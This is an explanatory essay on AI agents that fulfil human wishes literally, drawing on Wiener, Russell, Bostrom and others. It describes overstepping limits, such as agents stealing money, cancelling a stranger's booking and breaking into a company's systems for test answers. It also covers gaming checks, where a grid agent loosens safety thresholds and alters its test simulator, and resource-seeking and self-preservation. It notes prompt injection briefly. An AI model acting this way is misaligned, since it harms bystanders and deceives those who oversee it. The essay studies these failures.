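# Side effects of an AI that grants human wishes literally

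## What it means to grant a wish literally

An AI system grants a wish literally when it brings about what the words of the wish describe without meeting the conditions that the speaker took for granted. This worry appears in old folk tales about genies and enchanted objects, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to machines in 1960. It has become a practical concern now that people give everyday tasks to AI systems that can send email, spend money and run programs on their own.

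Suppose a man who cannot sleep tells such a system, "I want my noisy neighbours gone." The system could grant this wish literally by sending their landlord forged complaints until he evicts them, or by arranging their deaths.

A woman might tell the system, "I want a million pounds." The system could grant her wish literally by breaking into a bank's computers and moving a million pounds from other customers' accounts into hers.

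### Objectives, plans and the people next door

The man and the woman are the wishers, the people whose requests the AI carries out. The family next door and the bank's customers are bystanders, people whom the AI's actions affect even though they made no request.

The system in both stories is an agent. In AI theory, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat, but in discussions of current products the word usually means an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending, buying or deleting things. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, AI researchers have designed agents in the same basic way since the field's early decades. People supply an objective, which is a stated measure of success, and the machine looks for actions that are expected to achieve it. Russell (2022) calls this the standard model of AI in *If We Succeed*. In its simplest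 version, a program has a goal and a number for each action, called its cost, and it searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

Suppose the woman's objective is the balance of her account. The AI could help her start a business, which may take twenty years and may fail, or it could carry out the break-in, which takes a night. If the break-in is likely to work, it ranks higher, because the ranking counts only the balance. The customers' loss is a side effect, meaning a change the AI causes that she didn't ask for. Side effects aren't necessarily wrong. A successful business would also cost its competitors money, but few people would call that theft.

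Most people would say that the break-in should never have been on the list. They have in mind a side constraint, a limit on what the AI may do, however much breaking it would help achieve the goal. This is stricter than deducting points for stealing, because a large enough wish would outweigh the deduction, and an AI that left the bank alone for a million might rob it for a billion. A side constraint rules out plans before the AI ranks them. Let P be the set of all plans open to the AI and O(p) the score of plan p on the objective. Without side constraints, the AI picks the plan in P with the highest O(p); with them, it picks the highest-scoring plan from a permitted subset of P, even when a plan outside the subset scores higher.

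Leaving all this out is called naive preference satisfaction, which means treating a stated desire as all that matters and fulfilling it as fully as possible. Its first mistake is to assume that the sentence states everything the wisher wants. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford scientist who studies how people and robots interact, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*. People asked what they want from a self-driving car will say "collision avoidance", but a car that pursues only that drives too slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. The second mistake is to assume that only the wisher's wants matter. Even if the woman is happy with her million, the bank's customers have still lost money.

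Requests between people seldom go this badly. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a July 2026 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, gives as its first example a friend asked to fetch coffee. The friend pours a cup or buys one, and doesn't have to be told not to bring back a sack of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. No one could rule out every such misreading in advance. The essay illustrates this with a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant, which is true but no use to a thirsty person.

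### From Midas to machines

King Midas asked the god Dionysus for the power to turn everything he touched into gold. His bread, his wine and his daughter all turned to gold. Schneier and Raghavan point out in *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026) that the gods did not cheat him. He got what he asked for, but he could not list in advance every restriction the wish needed.

"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, is closer to the bank example. A sergeant-major comes home from India with a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His host takes it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the host's son works brings news that the son has died in an accident there. The company admits no responsibility but offers the parents £200 in consolation. They wish for their son to come back. Something knocks at the door in the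 dark, and they use the last wish to send it away.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retold this story as a warning about machines. He expected bad results whenever two parties as foreign to each other as a person and a machine work towards a common purpose that they have not fully communicated. A machine may act so fast, or so irrevocably, that nobody has the information to step in before it has finished. In that case, he warned, people must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his industrial example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

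In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that magic, if it grants anything, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected machines that learn to be just as literal-minded. Someone who asks for £200 without adding that their son must survive will get £200 whether the son lives or dies. A machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the programmers have included survival in the definition of winning. Wiener explained that people mostly get away with careless wishes because they pursue them in stages, compare each stage with what they had hoped for, and turn back when it looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the goal.

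Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave the comparison with Midas a mathematical form. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Midas's objective covers the quantity of gold but not his dinner or his daughter. The sleepless man's objective covers whether the family is next door, but not where they go instead or whether they are alive. Russell extends Wiener's point that the wish omits the son's life by adding that a strong optimiser will often sacrifice whatever the wish omits.

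Midas could have worded his wish better. A reader of Schneier and Raghavan objected that he might have wished for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold. Russell suggested that the machine repair the wish instead. In an interview with Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he imagined a robot that asks Midas whether he also means his food, drink and relatives, then offers to turn to gold only what he points at while saying a magic word. Russell treats a request as evidence of what a person wants, and that evidence can be mistaken. Either repair would have saved Midas's daughter. But Midas was thinking about gold, and only someone already thinking about things like food would see that the wish needed repairing.

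### A misread wish and a wish fulfilled by harmful means

The word "genie" covers two different failures. Schneier and Raghavan give each a name and propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far AI agents stray from what people meant.

A Dionysus genie does something that fits the words of a wish but isn't what the person meant. You ask for coffee and it buys a coffee plantation. You ask it to deal with spam calls and it gets the phone company to change your number, which stops the spam but also stops calls from people who have the old number. For the sleepless man, the equivalent would be an AI that sells his house, which gets him away from his noisy neighbours but leaves him with nowhere to live. For the woman, it would be an AI that takes out a loan, which puts a million pounds in her account but leaves her owing it with interest.

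A golem genie brings about what its user wanted but does harm along the way. The name comes from the Golem of Prague, a clay figure that guarded its community to unreasonable extremes until someone erased the word on its forehead. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a popular concert where the ticket site holds buyers in a virtual waiting room and admits them a few at a time. The agent rents servers and poses as millions of buyers, which raises its user's chances of getting a ticket and lowers everyone else's. Smaller cases have really happened, such as the assistant in CSIRO's *AI Alignment* that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to move its user up a waiting list. The bank theft is a golem case, and so are the forged complaints if the man wanted the family to move out.

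A rough test is to show the wisher the result but not the method. A woman who wished for money would say that a loan in her account is not what she meant, but she would be delighted to find stolen money there if she had no idea where it came from.

The test matters because the two failures need different fixes. An AI that understood the wisher better would not take out the loan, since it would know that she wants to be rich and not in debt. The same understanding might not stop it from robbing the bank. Most wishers would be horrified by the theft, and an AI that gave weight to their horror would avoid it, but some wishers would not much mind, and the customers have a claim to their savings either way. Schneier and Raghavan avoid part of this difficulty by asking what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. That standard rules out the robbery even for a callous wisher, but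 it relies on an outside judge and not only on the wisher's own preferences.

The line between the two is not sharp, and Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that a single botched task can fall on both sides of it. If the AI kills the neighbours to give a man quiet nights, it has both misread his wish and gravely wronged them. "The Monkey's Paw" is also a mixed case. The father receives exactly the sum he had in mind, but through the death of someone he would never have traded for money. In the old tales, the harm nearly always reaches the wisher, who regrets the wish, and the listener learns to be careful. When the harm falls on strangers, the wisher may never hear of it.

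### Misuse, incompetence and manipulation

A person who tells an AI to rob a bank is misusing it. In misuse, the AI does damage by doing exactly what the person means, so understanding the request better makes things worse. Russell treats misuse as a separate problem, and his examples include cybercrime and surveillance. A filter that refuses harmful requests is a sensible defence against misuse, but it wouldn't stop "I want a million pounds", because that request isn't harmful. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* about an OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems to find the answers to a test. They argue that screening the instructions could not have prevented the break-in, because the instructions were fine. The wish for the neighbours to be "gone" is less clear-cut, because some people who say it do mean violence,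 and then it is a harmful request.

Incompetence is different from granting a wish literally. If you ask for the third quarter's figures and get the second quarter's, the task has failed, and Schneier and Raghavan do not count that as genie behaviour. An AI that sends the man's noise complaint to the wrong council has not granted his wish. Better systems make fewer mistakes of this kind, but literal fulfilment can take considerable skill, as robbing a bank would. When voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa misunderstood a request, the result was annoying but rarely dangerous, because they could do so little.

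Manipulation by an outsider also differs from literal fulfilment, because it adds a request that the wisher didn't make. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the AI will read, such as a web page or an email, and the AI acts on them. A swindler might use this to get the woman's agent to send her savings abroad.

None of this requires the AI to be hostile. According to Russell, a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly are enough to cause the problem. The machine need not become conscious and form goals of its own. One of Wiener's cautionary tales fits badly because its jinni, from the *Arabian Nights*, bears a grudge and has vowed to kill whoever frees him from his jar. A better model is the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fetches water without malice until the house floods.

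The agent that robs the bank is carrying out its instruction, so a firmer command to follow instructions would not solve the problem. This also makes the failure hard to notice, since the woman's agent would report that it had finished the job. Software has traditionally failed by freezing or crashing, but AI agents, as Schneier and Raghavan observe, increasingly fail by continuing to do things their users do not want.

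## Common wishes and their cheapest literal fulfilments

### What people wish for

Researchers have collected wishes for about a century. In 1923 W. I. Thomas sorted them into four kinds: wishes for new experience, security, a response from other people, and recognition. Psychologists soon began asking people to make three wishes. *Wishing for Change in Japan and Canada* (Tafarodi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2011) recounts this history and cites a 1997 study by Laura King and Sheri Broyles for the point that people desire what they lack.

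People wish for what they lack, which partly explains why wishes leave so much out. A woman who wishes for a million pounds doesn't mention her freedom or her good name because she already has them. Midas didn't ask to keep his daughter for the same reason.

Tafarodi and colleagues asked 205 students in Toronto and Sapporo to imagine unlimited power to change their own lives, and to list the six changes they wanted most. The most common wish was for more money or material goods, listed by 43% of the students, ahead of better looks or fitness (34%) and a better world for everyone (33%). A better romantic life (21%) and better mental or physical well-being (20%) were less common. Only 9% wished for more recognition or approval, but 21% expected the average student at their university to wish for it. The students credited themselves with admirable wishes more readily than they credited others,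 so more of them may have wanted status than admitted it. In a study of teenagers described in innovations-report's *Wishful thinking*, 41% of the wishes were to be wealthy.

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its AI model Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they wanted from AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 19% mainly wanted to do better work, 14% wanted personal growth or well-being, 11% wanted more free time and 10% wanted financial independence. The respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so they don't represent the public. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI.

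Neither the interviews nor the student lists had a category for quiet or for safety. The closest category was "improved local conditions", which 9% of the students listed.

The interviews also showed that a person's first answer can be far from what they want. Many people began by talking about productivity, then gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Some who wanted AI to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. An AI that took the first answer as its whole goal could clear the inbox by accepting every request for work in it, so these people would get home later than before.

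In *Wish*, the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu places wishes between needs, which are more general, and intentions or goals, which are more specific. An agent needs a goal before it can rank plans, so somebody has to make the wish more exact. The simplest way is to assume that more is always better, which is often wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* describes research led by Matthew Hornsey, which found that people in many countries want only moderate amounts of pleasure, intelligence and personal freedom.

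### Eight wishes and who pays for them

Here are eight ordinary wishes, each with a literal target, such as a bank balance or a name on a list, and one easy way to reach it.

| Wish | Literal target | A cheap way to reach it | Who pays | Condition left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet from the neighbours | No noise comes from next door | Frighten the family into leaving | The family | The family stay safe and keep their home |
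| Money | The wisher's account holds a million pounds | Take it from other people's accounts | The bank's customers | The money is honestly hers |
| Love | A particular woman says she loves the wisher | Cut her off from her friends and deceive her | The woman | She would still choose him if she knew everything |
| Health | The wisher's heart keeps beating | Keep the body going on machines | The wisher | The extra years are worth living |
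| Happiness | The wisher feels pleasure all day | Keep the wisher drugged | The wisher | The wisher still has a life to be happy about |
| Safety | No accident or attack harms the wisher | Lock the wisher indoors | The wisher | The wisher can still go out |
| Status | The wisher ranks first | Spread lies about the rivals | The rivals | The wisher earns the rank |
| A place in something full | The wisher's name is on the list | Cancel a stranger's booking | The stranger | The wisher waits their turn |

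Some of these wishes have harmless plans that are even cheaper. Earplugs cost a few pounds, and if the man had asked only for quiet nights, an AI would have done well to buy him a pair. The harmful plans are cheapest when the wording rules out the easy, harmless ones, as "gone" rules out earplugs, or when the honest route is slow and the AI doesn't count other people's losses as a cost.

The unstated conditions fall into four kinds. The first protects bystanders, such as the family and the bank's customers, and the second protects the wisher. The third rules out changing a person's mind or body when the wisher wanted the world to change. The fourth concerns things like rank and places in a queue, which one person can gain only if another loses.

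### The neighbours and the bank

The sleepless man's AI has many ways to silence the house next door. It could write the family a polite note, ask the council to measure the noise, pay for thicker windows, or offer the family money to move. It could also send anonymous threats until they left. Threats would take less of the man's time and money than windows, and they may work better than a note. The family would live in fear, lose their home and have to move the children to a new school. That harm far outweighs what the man would save, but he would bear none of it.

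An obvious repair, adding that the neighbours must stay in their home, would also forbid moves they want to make. If the family has been trying to sell for a year, an AI that finds them a buyer gets the man his quiet and the family their move. Plenty of people would like to move but give up on it, and Glăveanu cites research by Coulter (2013), who found that the risk of abandoning a wish to move rises considerably with age. If the noise comes from an elderly neighbour's television, helping him move is a kindness when he has been longing to live nearer his daughter, but offering that help every week is harassment when he wants to stay in the house until he dies.

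So the condition should perhaps be that the neighbours agree to leave. That works for the family with the house on the market, but it also allows an AI to get their agreement by inventing a plan for a motorway at the end of the garden. If the family are tenants, their landlord may agree to sell even though they want to stay. The family may also have their own AI and wish for the man to leave.

In every version of the story, the AI must not kill the neighbours. This is the easiest condition to think of, but it rules out few harmful methods, because the AI can still use threats and forged complaints without killing anyone.

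The bank example has the same difficulty. The rule "Never move money out of other people's accounts" would stop the theft, but it would also stop the woman from earning anything, since wages come from an employer's account and payments for sales come from customers' accounts.

The condition "never leave anyone much worse off" would still allow the theft. If the bank has a million customers, the AI could take one pound from each of them. No customer would suffer much and many wouldn't notice, but the woman would have stolen a million pounds. The condition fails because it limits each person's loss but not the total, and because theft can be wrong even when the victim hardly feels it.

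"Only with the owner's agreement" comes closer, because employers agree to pay wages and customers agree to buy. But suppose the bank has wrongly taken a million pounds from the woman and refuses to return it. Her AI could help her sue, and a court could order the bank to pay against its will. Few people would object, because the money was hers. The lawsuit and the break-in can leave the same balance in her account, but they differ in who was entitled to the money and how it changed hands, which the AI's target doesn't measure.

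### Harm to the wisher

A wish for health can harm the person who makes it, as Midas's wish harmed him. Schneier and Raghavan retell the myth of Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth, so he withers but cannot die. An AI with the goal of keeping a patient alive as long as possible could similarly prolong the patient's life in intensive care while their body deteriorates.

A wish for money can hurt the wisher in a smaller way. Harpaz (2002), an Israeli study that Glăveanu cites, found that the vast majority of people wanted to keep working even if they won a large lottery prize. An AI that got the woman her million and then quit her job for her would be doing something most of those people would not want.

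An AI with the goal of avoiding complaints could succeed by leaving the wisher unable to complain. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until the future fits the user's description. The user can object by pressing an Emergency Regret Button, and the device counts any future in which they press it as extremely bad. In the story, the user has barely begun to reach for the button when a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes them. Because they never press it, the device counts this future as excellent.

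Conditions that protect the wisher also have exceptions. "Never injure the wisher" would have saved Midas from starving, but it would forbid surgery. "Never lock the wisher out of anything" would protect the person shut indoors for safety, but it would prevent the AI from helping a gambler who asks it to block his betting accounts and ignore him when he begs to have them back.

### Changing a person instead of the world

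An AI could grant a sleepless man's wish for quiet nights by making him deaf. The best-known examples of this kind of failure come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

Programmers who give a very capable AI the goal of making people smile may expect it to tell jokes. The AI could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which takes less work than amusing them. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

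Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation: the AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The term covers every case in the table above, including the bank theft, if "programmers" includes the people who make the wishes. Danaher explains that people have innate and learned filters that keep such plans from occurring to them, and a machine may lack these filters. In Bostrom's account, the AI may understand that nobody meant paralysis, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what the programmers meant.

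Christof Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* (2021), objects that this definition relies too much on the word "intention". He doesn't think a friend violates anyone's intentions by making a ham sandwich for a vegetarian who asked for a sandwich without mentioning their diet. "Make us smile" leaves far more open. Programmers would have to decide what counts as a smile, whether to count smiles or measure how long they last, and who "us" is, since a careless definition of "us" could result in many smiling corpses.

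Wolf-Brenner's other point is harder to answer. People use AI to find solutions they haven't thought of, and nobody can intend a particular solution before knowing it exists. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised observers with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. It had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Its designers didn't intend the move, but it would be odd to call it perverse.

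He is right that surprise doesn't make a plan bad. Move 37 injured nobody and altered nobody's mind. Lee lost the match, but he had agreed to play and AlphaGo kept to the rules. In one of Wolf-Brenner's own examples, an AI reduces deaths in childbirth by sterilising every man. That plan is surprising too, but it is bad because of what it does to people, and it would still be bad if the programmers had foreseen it.

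Love is the most ordinary wish in this group. To win a woman for its user, an AI could drive away her friends, lie to her about her partner and learn which messages make her anxious enough to reply. She might eventually say, sincerely, that she loves him. Asking her wouldn't reveal the problem, because her answer would reflect feelings the AI had manipulated.

An AI should not refuse altogether to alter people's feelings, because many wishes are requests to change the wisher's own mind. In Anthropic's interviews, personal transformation was the second most common hope, and about a fifth of the people in that group wanted support with their mental health. An AI that refused would have been no use to a lawyer in India who described a phobia of maths left over from school, and who had gone back to trigonometry with an AI's help.

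Stuart Russell, in an interview with Quanta Magazine, suggested that machines should learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about how their preferences may be changed. Someone afraid of flying might welcome patient conversation and a practice flight, but be furious to learn that the AI had arranged for a sedative in their coffee, even though either approach could get them onto the plane.

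### Places and prizes that someone else must lose

When all twenty places in a gym class are taken, the AI can fit in a twenty-first person only by removing someone, unless the gym adds a place. The bank case is different, because the woman could earn a million pounds without anyone being robbed.

Adding "make sure nobody loses" to a wish for a place in a full class doesn't work, because someone else misses out however the AI gets the place. If the AI watches the booking page and reserves a place the moment it becomes free, someone slower misses it, and most people would accept that. If it cancels a stranger's booking, the person who misses the class already had a place. The unstated condition is that the AI follows the procedure for allocating places, which may be first come, first served, a waiting list or a lottery.

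The procedure can also have exceptions. In a hospital emergency department, a patient with a suspected heart attack should go ahead of someone with a sprained wrist who arrived two hours earlier, so an AI that always kept to the order of arrival would treat them in the wrong order. An airline with too many passengers may pay one of them to take a later flight, but an AI that never took another person's seat would have to turn down a seat that its owner was glad to sell.

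A wish for status is harder to satisfy, because how someone gets it is often part of what they want. Tafarodi and colleagues give the example of a twelve-year-old who dreams of winning the Nobel Prize in Literature. Her dream includes learning to write well, producing a body of work and having readers admire it, so a ceremony, a medal and a cheque for 10 million kronor wouldn't be enough. An AI could get her the medal by ruining the reputations of better writers. Even if it found a way that hurt nobody, such as writing the books for her, she still wouldn't have what she dreamed of.

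The value of a school grade depends partly on what classmates get. Wolf-Brenner imagines an AI that improves children's grades by giving them the answers before the test. This would move one child ahead of classmates who studied, but if the AI does it for the whole class, nobody moves ahead and the teacher can no longer use the grades to see who needs help.

### Would a sensible designer build such a wish-granter?

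All these examples assume an AI that takes one sentence as its only goal. A reader of Katja Grace's 2014 post *Superintelligence 12*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reasonably objected that a sensibly designed mind would not combine everything it cares about into a single objective. People have many small aims, and they look for a solution that is good enough rather than the best one possible, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

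Satisficing would help with some of the wishes. An AI that stopped at a moderate amount of pleasure would have no reason to leave the electrodes on all day. But satisficing wouldn't prevent the bank theft, because the woman asked for a fixed sum and an AI could steal exactly a million pounds.

A better defence is to give the AI many aims. If it also puts enough weight on other people's property, it will leave the bank alone. But the added aim works by supplying a condition the wish left out, so the designer still has to know which conditions are missing.

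Danaher discusses a general version of this reply, which he calls the "careful programming objection". It holds that designers control an AI's goals, so they can choose goals that are compatible with human flourishing. He reports Yudkowsky's answer that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you were calling. Yudkowsky was writing about machines powerful enough to reshape the future. His comparison overstates the danger for an agent that runs errands, since an AI that respected life and property but jumped queues would do much less damage than one that respected nothing. Danaher wasn't sure what to make of Bostrom's more far-fetched possibilities.

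The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes, thinks that predictions of AI disaster project the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a reasonable criticism of stories in which machines want power, but it doesn't apply to the bank theft, where the AI's only goal is the one the woman gave it.

In a 2015 talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom called scenarios like the paralysed smiles "cartoon examples" and said that things might well not go wrong in these particular ways. His general point was much the same as Wiener's warning about the purposes people put into machines.

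Sensible people have built systems with narrow objectives. YouTube, for example, used recommendation algorithms to maximise viewing time. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who watched videos about jogging and then got recommendations for videos about ultramarathons. After she watched footage of Donald Trump's campaign rallies, the site offered her white supremacist rants. The engineers probably didn't intend this, but it is much easier to measure viewing time than whether people are glad afterwards that they watched.

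Customers choose most of an AI agent's goals, and they state them hurriedly and in ordinary language. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce costs, and the agent cancels an essential emergency service. Even if the agent's designer was careful, the manager who typed the request may never have thought about the emergency service.

If designers have built the missing conditions into a product, its users can make these wishes safely. The examples then become useful as tests, in which a tester gives the agent a wish and sees which plan it picks. The paralysed smile is a poor test because no current product could carry it out. The full gym class is a better one, since an AI agent has already cancelled a stranger's booking.

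## Why a thorough search finds the harmful plan

Suppose the sleepless man's AI measures success by the number of quiet nights he gets in a year, and it has five possible plans. Earplugs would give him only 200 quiet nights, since they fall out and let the bass through. Soundproofing would give him 300. An agreement with the neighbours to turn the music off at eleven would give him 330. Getting the landlord to evict them by making false complaints would give him 360, since the next tenants would throw a few parties. Making their house unliveable would give him all 365, because nobody could move in.

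The AI's objective stays the same as it thinks of more plans, but the plan it chooses changes. When it has thought only of earplugs, it buys earplugs. When it thinks of soundproofing, it switches to that, and when it thinks of an agreement, it goes to talk to the neighbours. So far, more thinking has helped the man and done the family almost no harm. Then the AI thinks of eviction and drops the agreement to gain 30 nights. Finally, it thinks of making the house unliveable and drops eviction to gain five more.

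The objective omits what the family loses. The table below adds that loss, using invented figures measured in quiet nights. A loss of 400 is a harm that would take 400 quiet nights to outweigh.

| Plan | Stated value (quiet nights) | Neighbours' loss | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earplugs | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Soundproofing | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Agreement with the neighbours | 330 | 10 | 320 |
| Eviction on false complaints | 360 | 400 | −40 |
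| Making their house unliveable | 365 | 1,000 | −635 |

The agreement has the highest true value, and the AI's final choice has the lowest. The agreement remains the best option as long as eviction does more than 40 nights' worth of harm and wrecking the house does more than 45.

A real search may come across the plans in any order. If the AI considers one of the five at random, there is a 40% chance that it is harmful. If it considers two, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 70%, and with three it is 90%. With four it is certain, because only three of the plans are harmless. The AI chooses a harmful plan whenever it considers one, because both harmful plans score higher than all the harmless ones.

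A thorough search does damage here only because the highest-scoring plans are harmful. If a new kind of window could give the man a quiet night every night of the year, a thorough search would find it, while a less thorough one might stop at eviction before reaching it.

Omitting a loss is also much worse than undervaluing it. If the AI counted just a tenth of the family's loss, the agreement would score 329, eviction 320 and the unliveable house 265, so the AI would choose the agreement. A bigger prize could still outweigh a small deduction, and penalties for robbery have the same problem.

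### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Russell described this pattern when he wrote that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. If giving up some of what the objective leaves out brings more of what it includes, the optimiser makes the trade, however small the gain, and repeats it until nothing is left to give up or the trade stops bringing any gain. In the example, the AI makes a house uninhabitable for the sake of five nights' sleep.

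An optimiser has no reason to touch things that can't help it, such as a flower bed on the other side of town, but some things help with almost any goal. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces a longer version of the remark, in which Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. The man never mentioned money, but his AI could steal a million, buy the house next door and leave it empty.

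Russell's remark needs the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the remark is probably true when an AI maximises something, but less obviously true when a variable only has to reach a plausible value. A man who would be content with 300 quiet nights can get them with soundproofing. But holding a quantity steady can be dangerous too, as the post's title indicates. An AI that had to guarantee exactly 300 quiet nights, with as little variation as possible, would have a reason to control everyone who might throw a party.

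### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which leaving something out is certain to end badly. Their model has a person, who can change the world only through a robot, and the following parts:

- The state of the world, s, consists of L attributes, each of which is something the person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises.
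- Resources are scarce. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing leaves less room for the others.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest value that it can take.
- The robot receives a proxy, which is an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions, and the robot keeps improving it until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

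"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that, in its model, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's proxy goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them ended higher. The robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

This proof doesn't use U, so the result holds whether or not the person cares about the attribute. If the family's comfort competes with the man's quiet for the same resources, the robot reduces their comfort to its minimum, even if the man is fond of them.

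For any level of utility, however low, the main theorem gives two conditions under which a robot that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person who gave it that objective down to that level or below. The first is that, for every number u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee the compactness condition. If that condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without causing such a collapse.

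Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

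If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible site scores 5 on each, for a total utility of 20. A robot that maximises revenue plus quality raises both to about 7.1 and cuts diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The floor of zero is high enough to limit the loss. The floor is lower in the bank example, because a customer who loses their savings may also lose their house.

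### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, but not when it gets there. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the website, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. A robot that stopped early enough would have done some good. So would the sleepless man's AI if it had stopped thinking after the agreement.

The result also fails if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This protects the family, but it also rules out the agreement, because the family would lose something by turning the music off at eleven. The man would get soundproofing, with a true value of 300 instead of 320. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

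Another way to avoid this harm is to let the person replace the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step can then bring an improvement, provided that the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The robot must also waste nothing, move slowly enough for the person to keep up, and not obstruct the updates. Without the requirement about waste, the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain, and the only choice guaranteed to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once.

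The theorem has a narrower scope than some of the arguments it supports. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) compares it with Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human value is fragile, so that optimising the world for a slightly altered version of human values would produce a world that is worthless by the original ones. The theorem only covers alterations that leave something out altogether. An objective that includes everything but gets the weights wrong is outside its scope, and the neighbours' example shows that this mistake can be much milder. NeurIPS accepted the paper that presents the theorem, and its summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records a concern about whether the results apply to real-world settings. That concern is fair, because real goods rarely all compete for a single budget.

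### How much a designer would have to specify

Optimising a flawed objective harder doesn't always make the outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies this through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If the errors are modest for every plan, a plan with a very high score is probably good, but if a few plans have enormous errors, those plans fill the top of the ranking. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme successes, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. The family's loss is one of these extreme errors, since it is zero for earplugs and 1,000 for the winning plan.

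*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. The agent in the paper knows exactly how its environment works and maximises an objective that scores only outcomes, regardless of how it brings them about. An agent that acts without any information achieves little and does little damage, whereas one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the whole world. The paper sets a threshold between these two results and calls anything below it a catastrophe.

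To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least D/p bits about what the designer wants. D grows with the number of bits needed to single out one acceptable outcome. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. Dividing by p makes the total much larger because the agent often can't reach the outcome the designer picked, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

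In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts something down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. An agent that knew nothing would be harmless, since it could hardly get its code accepted.

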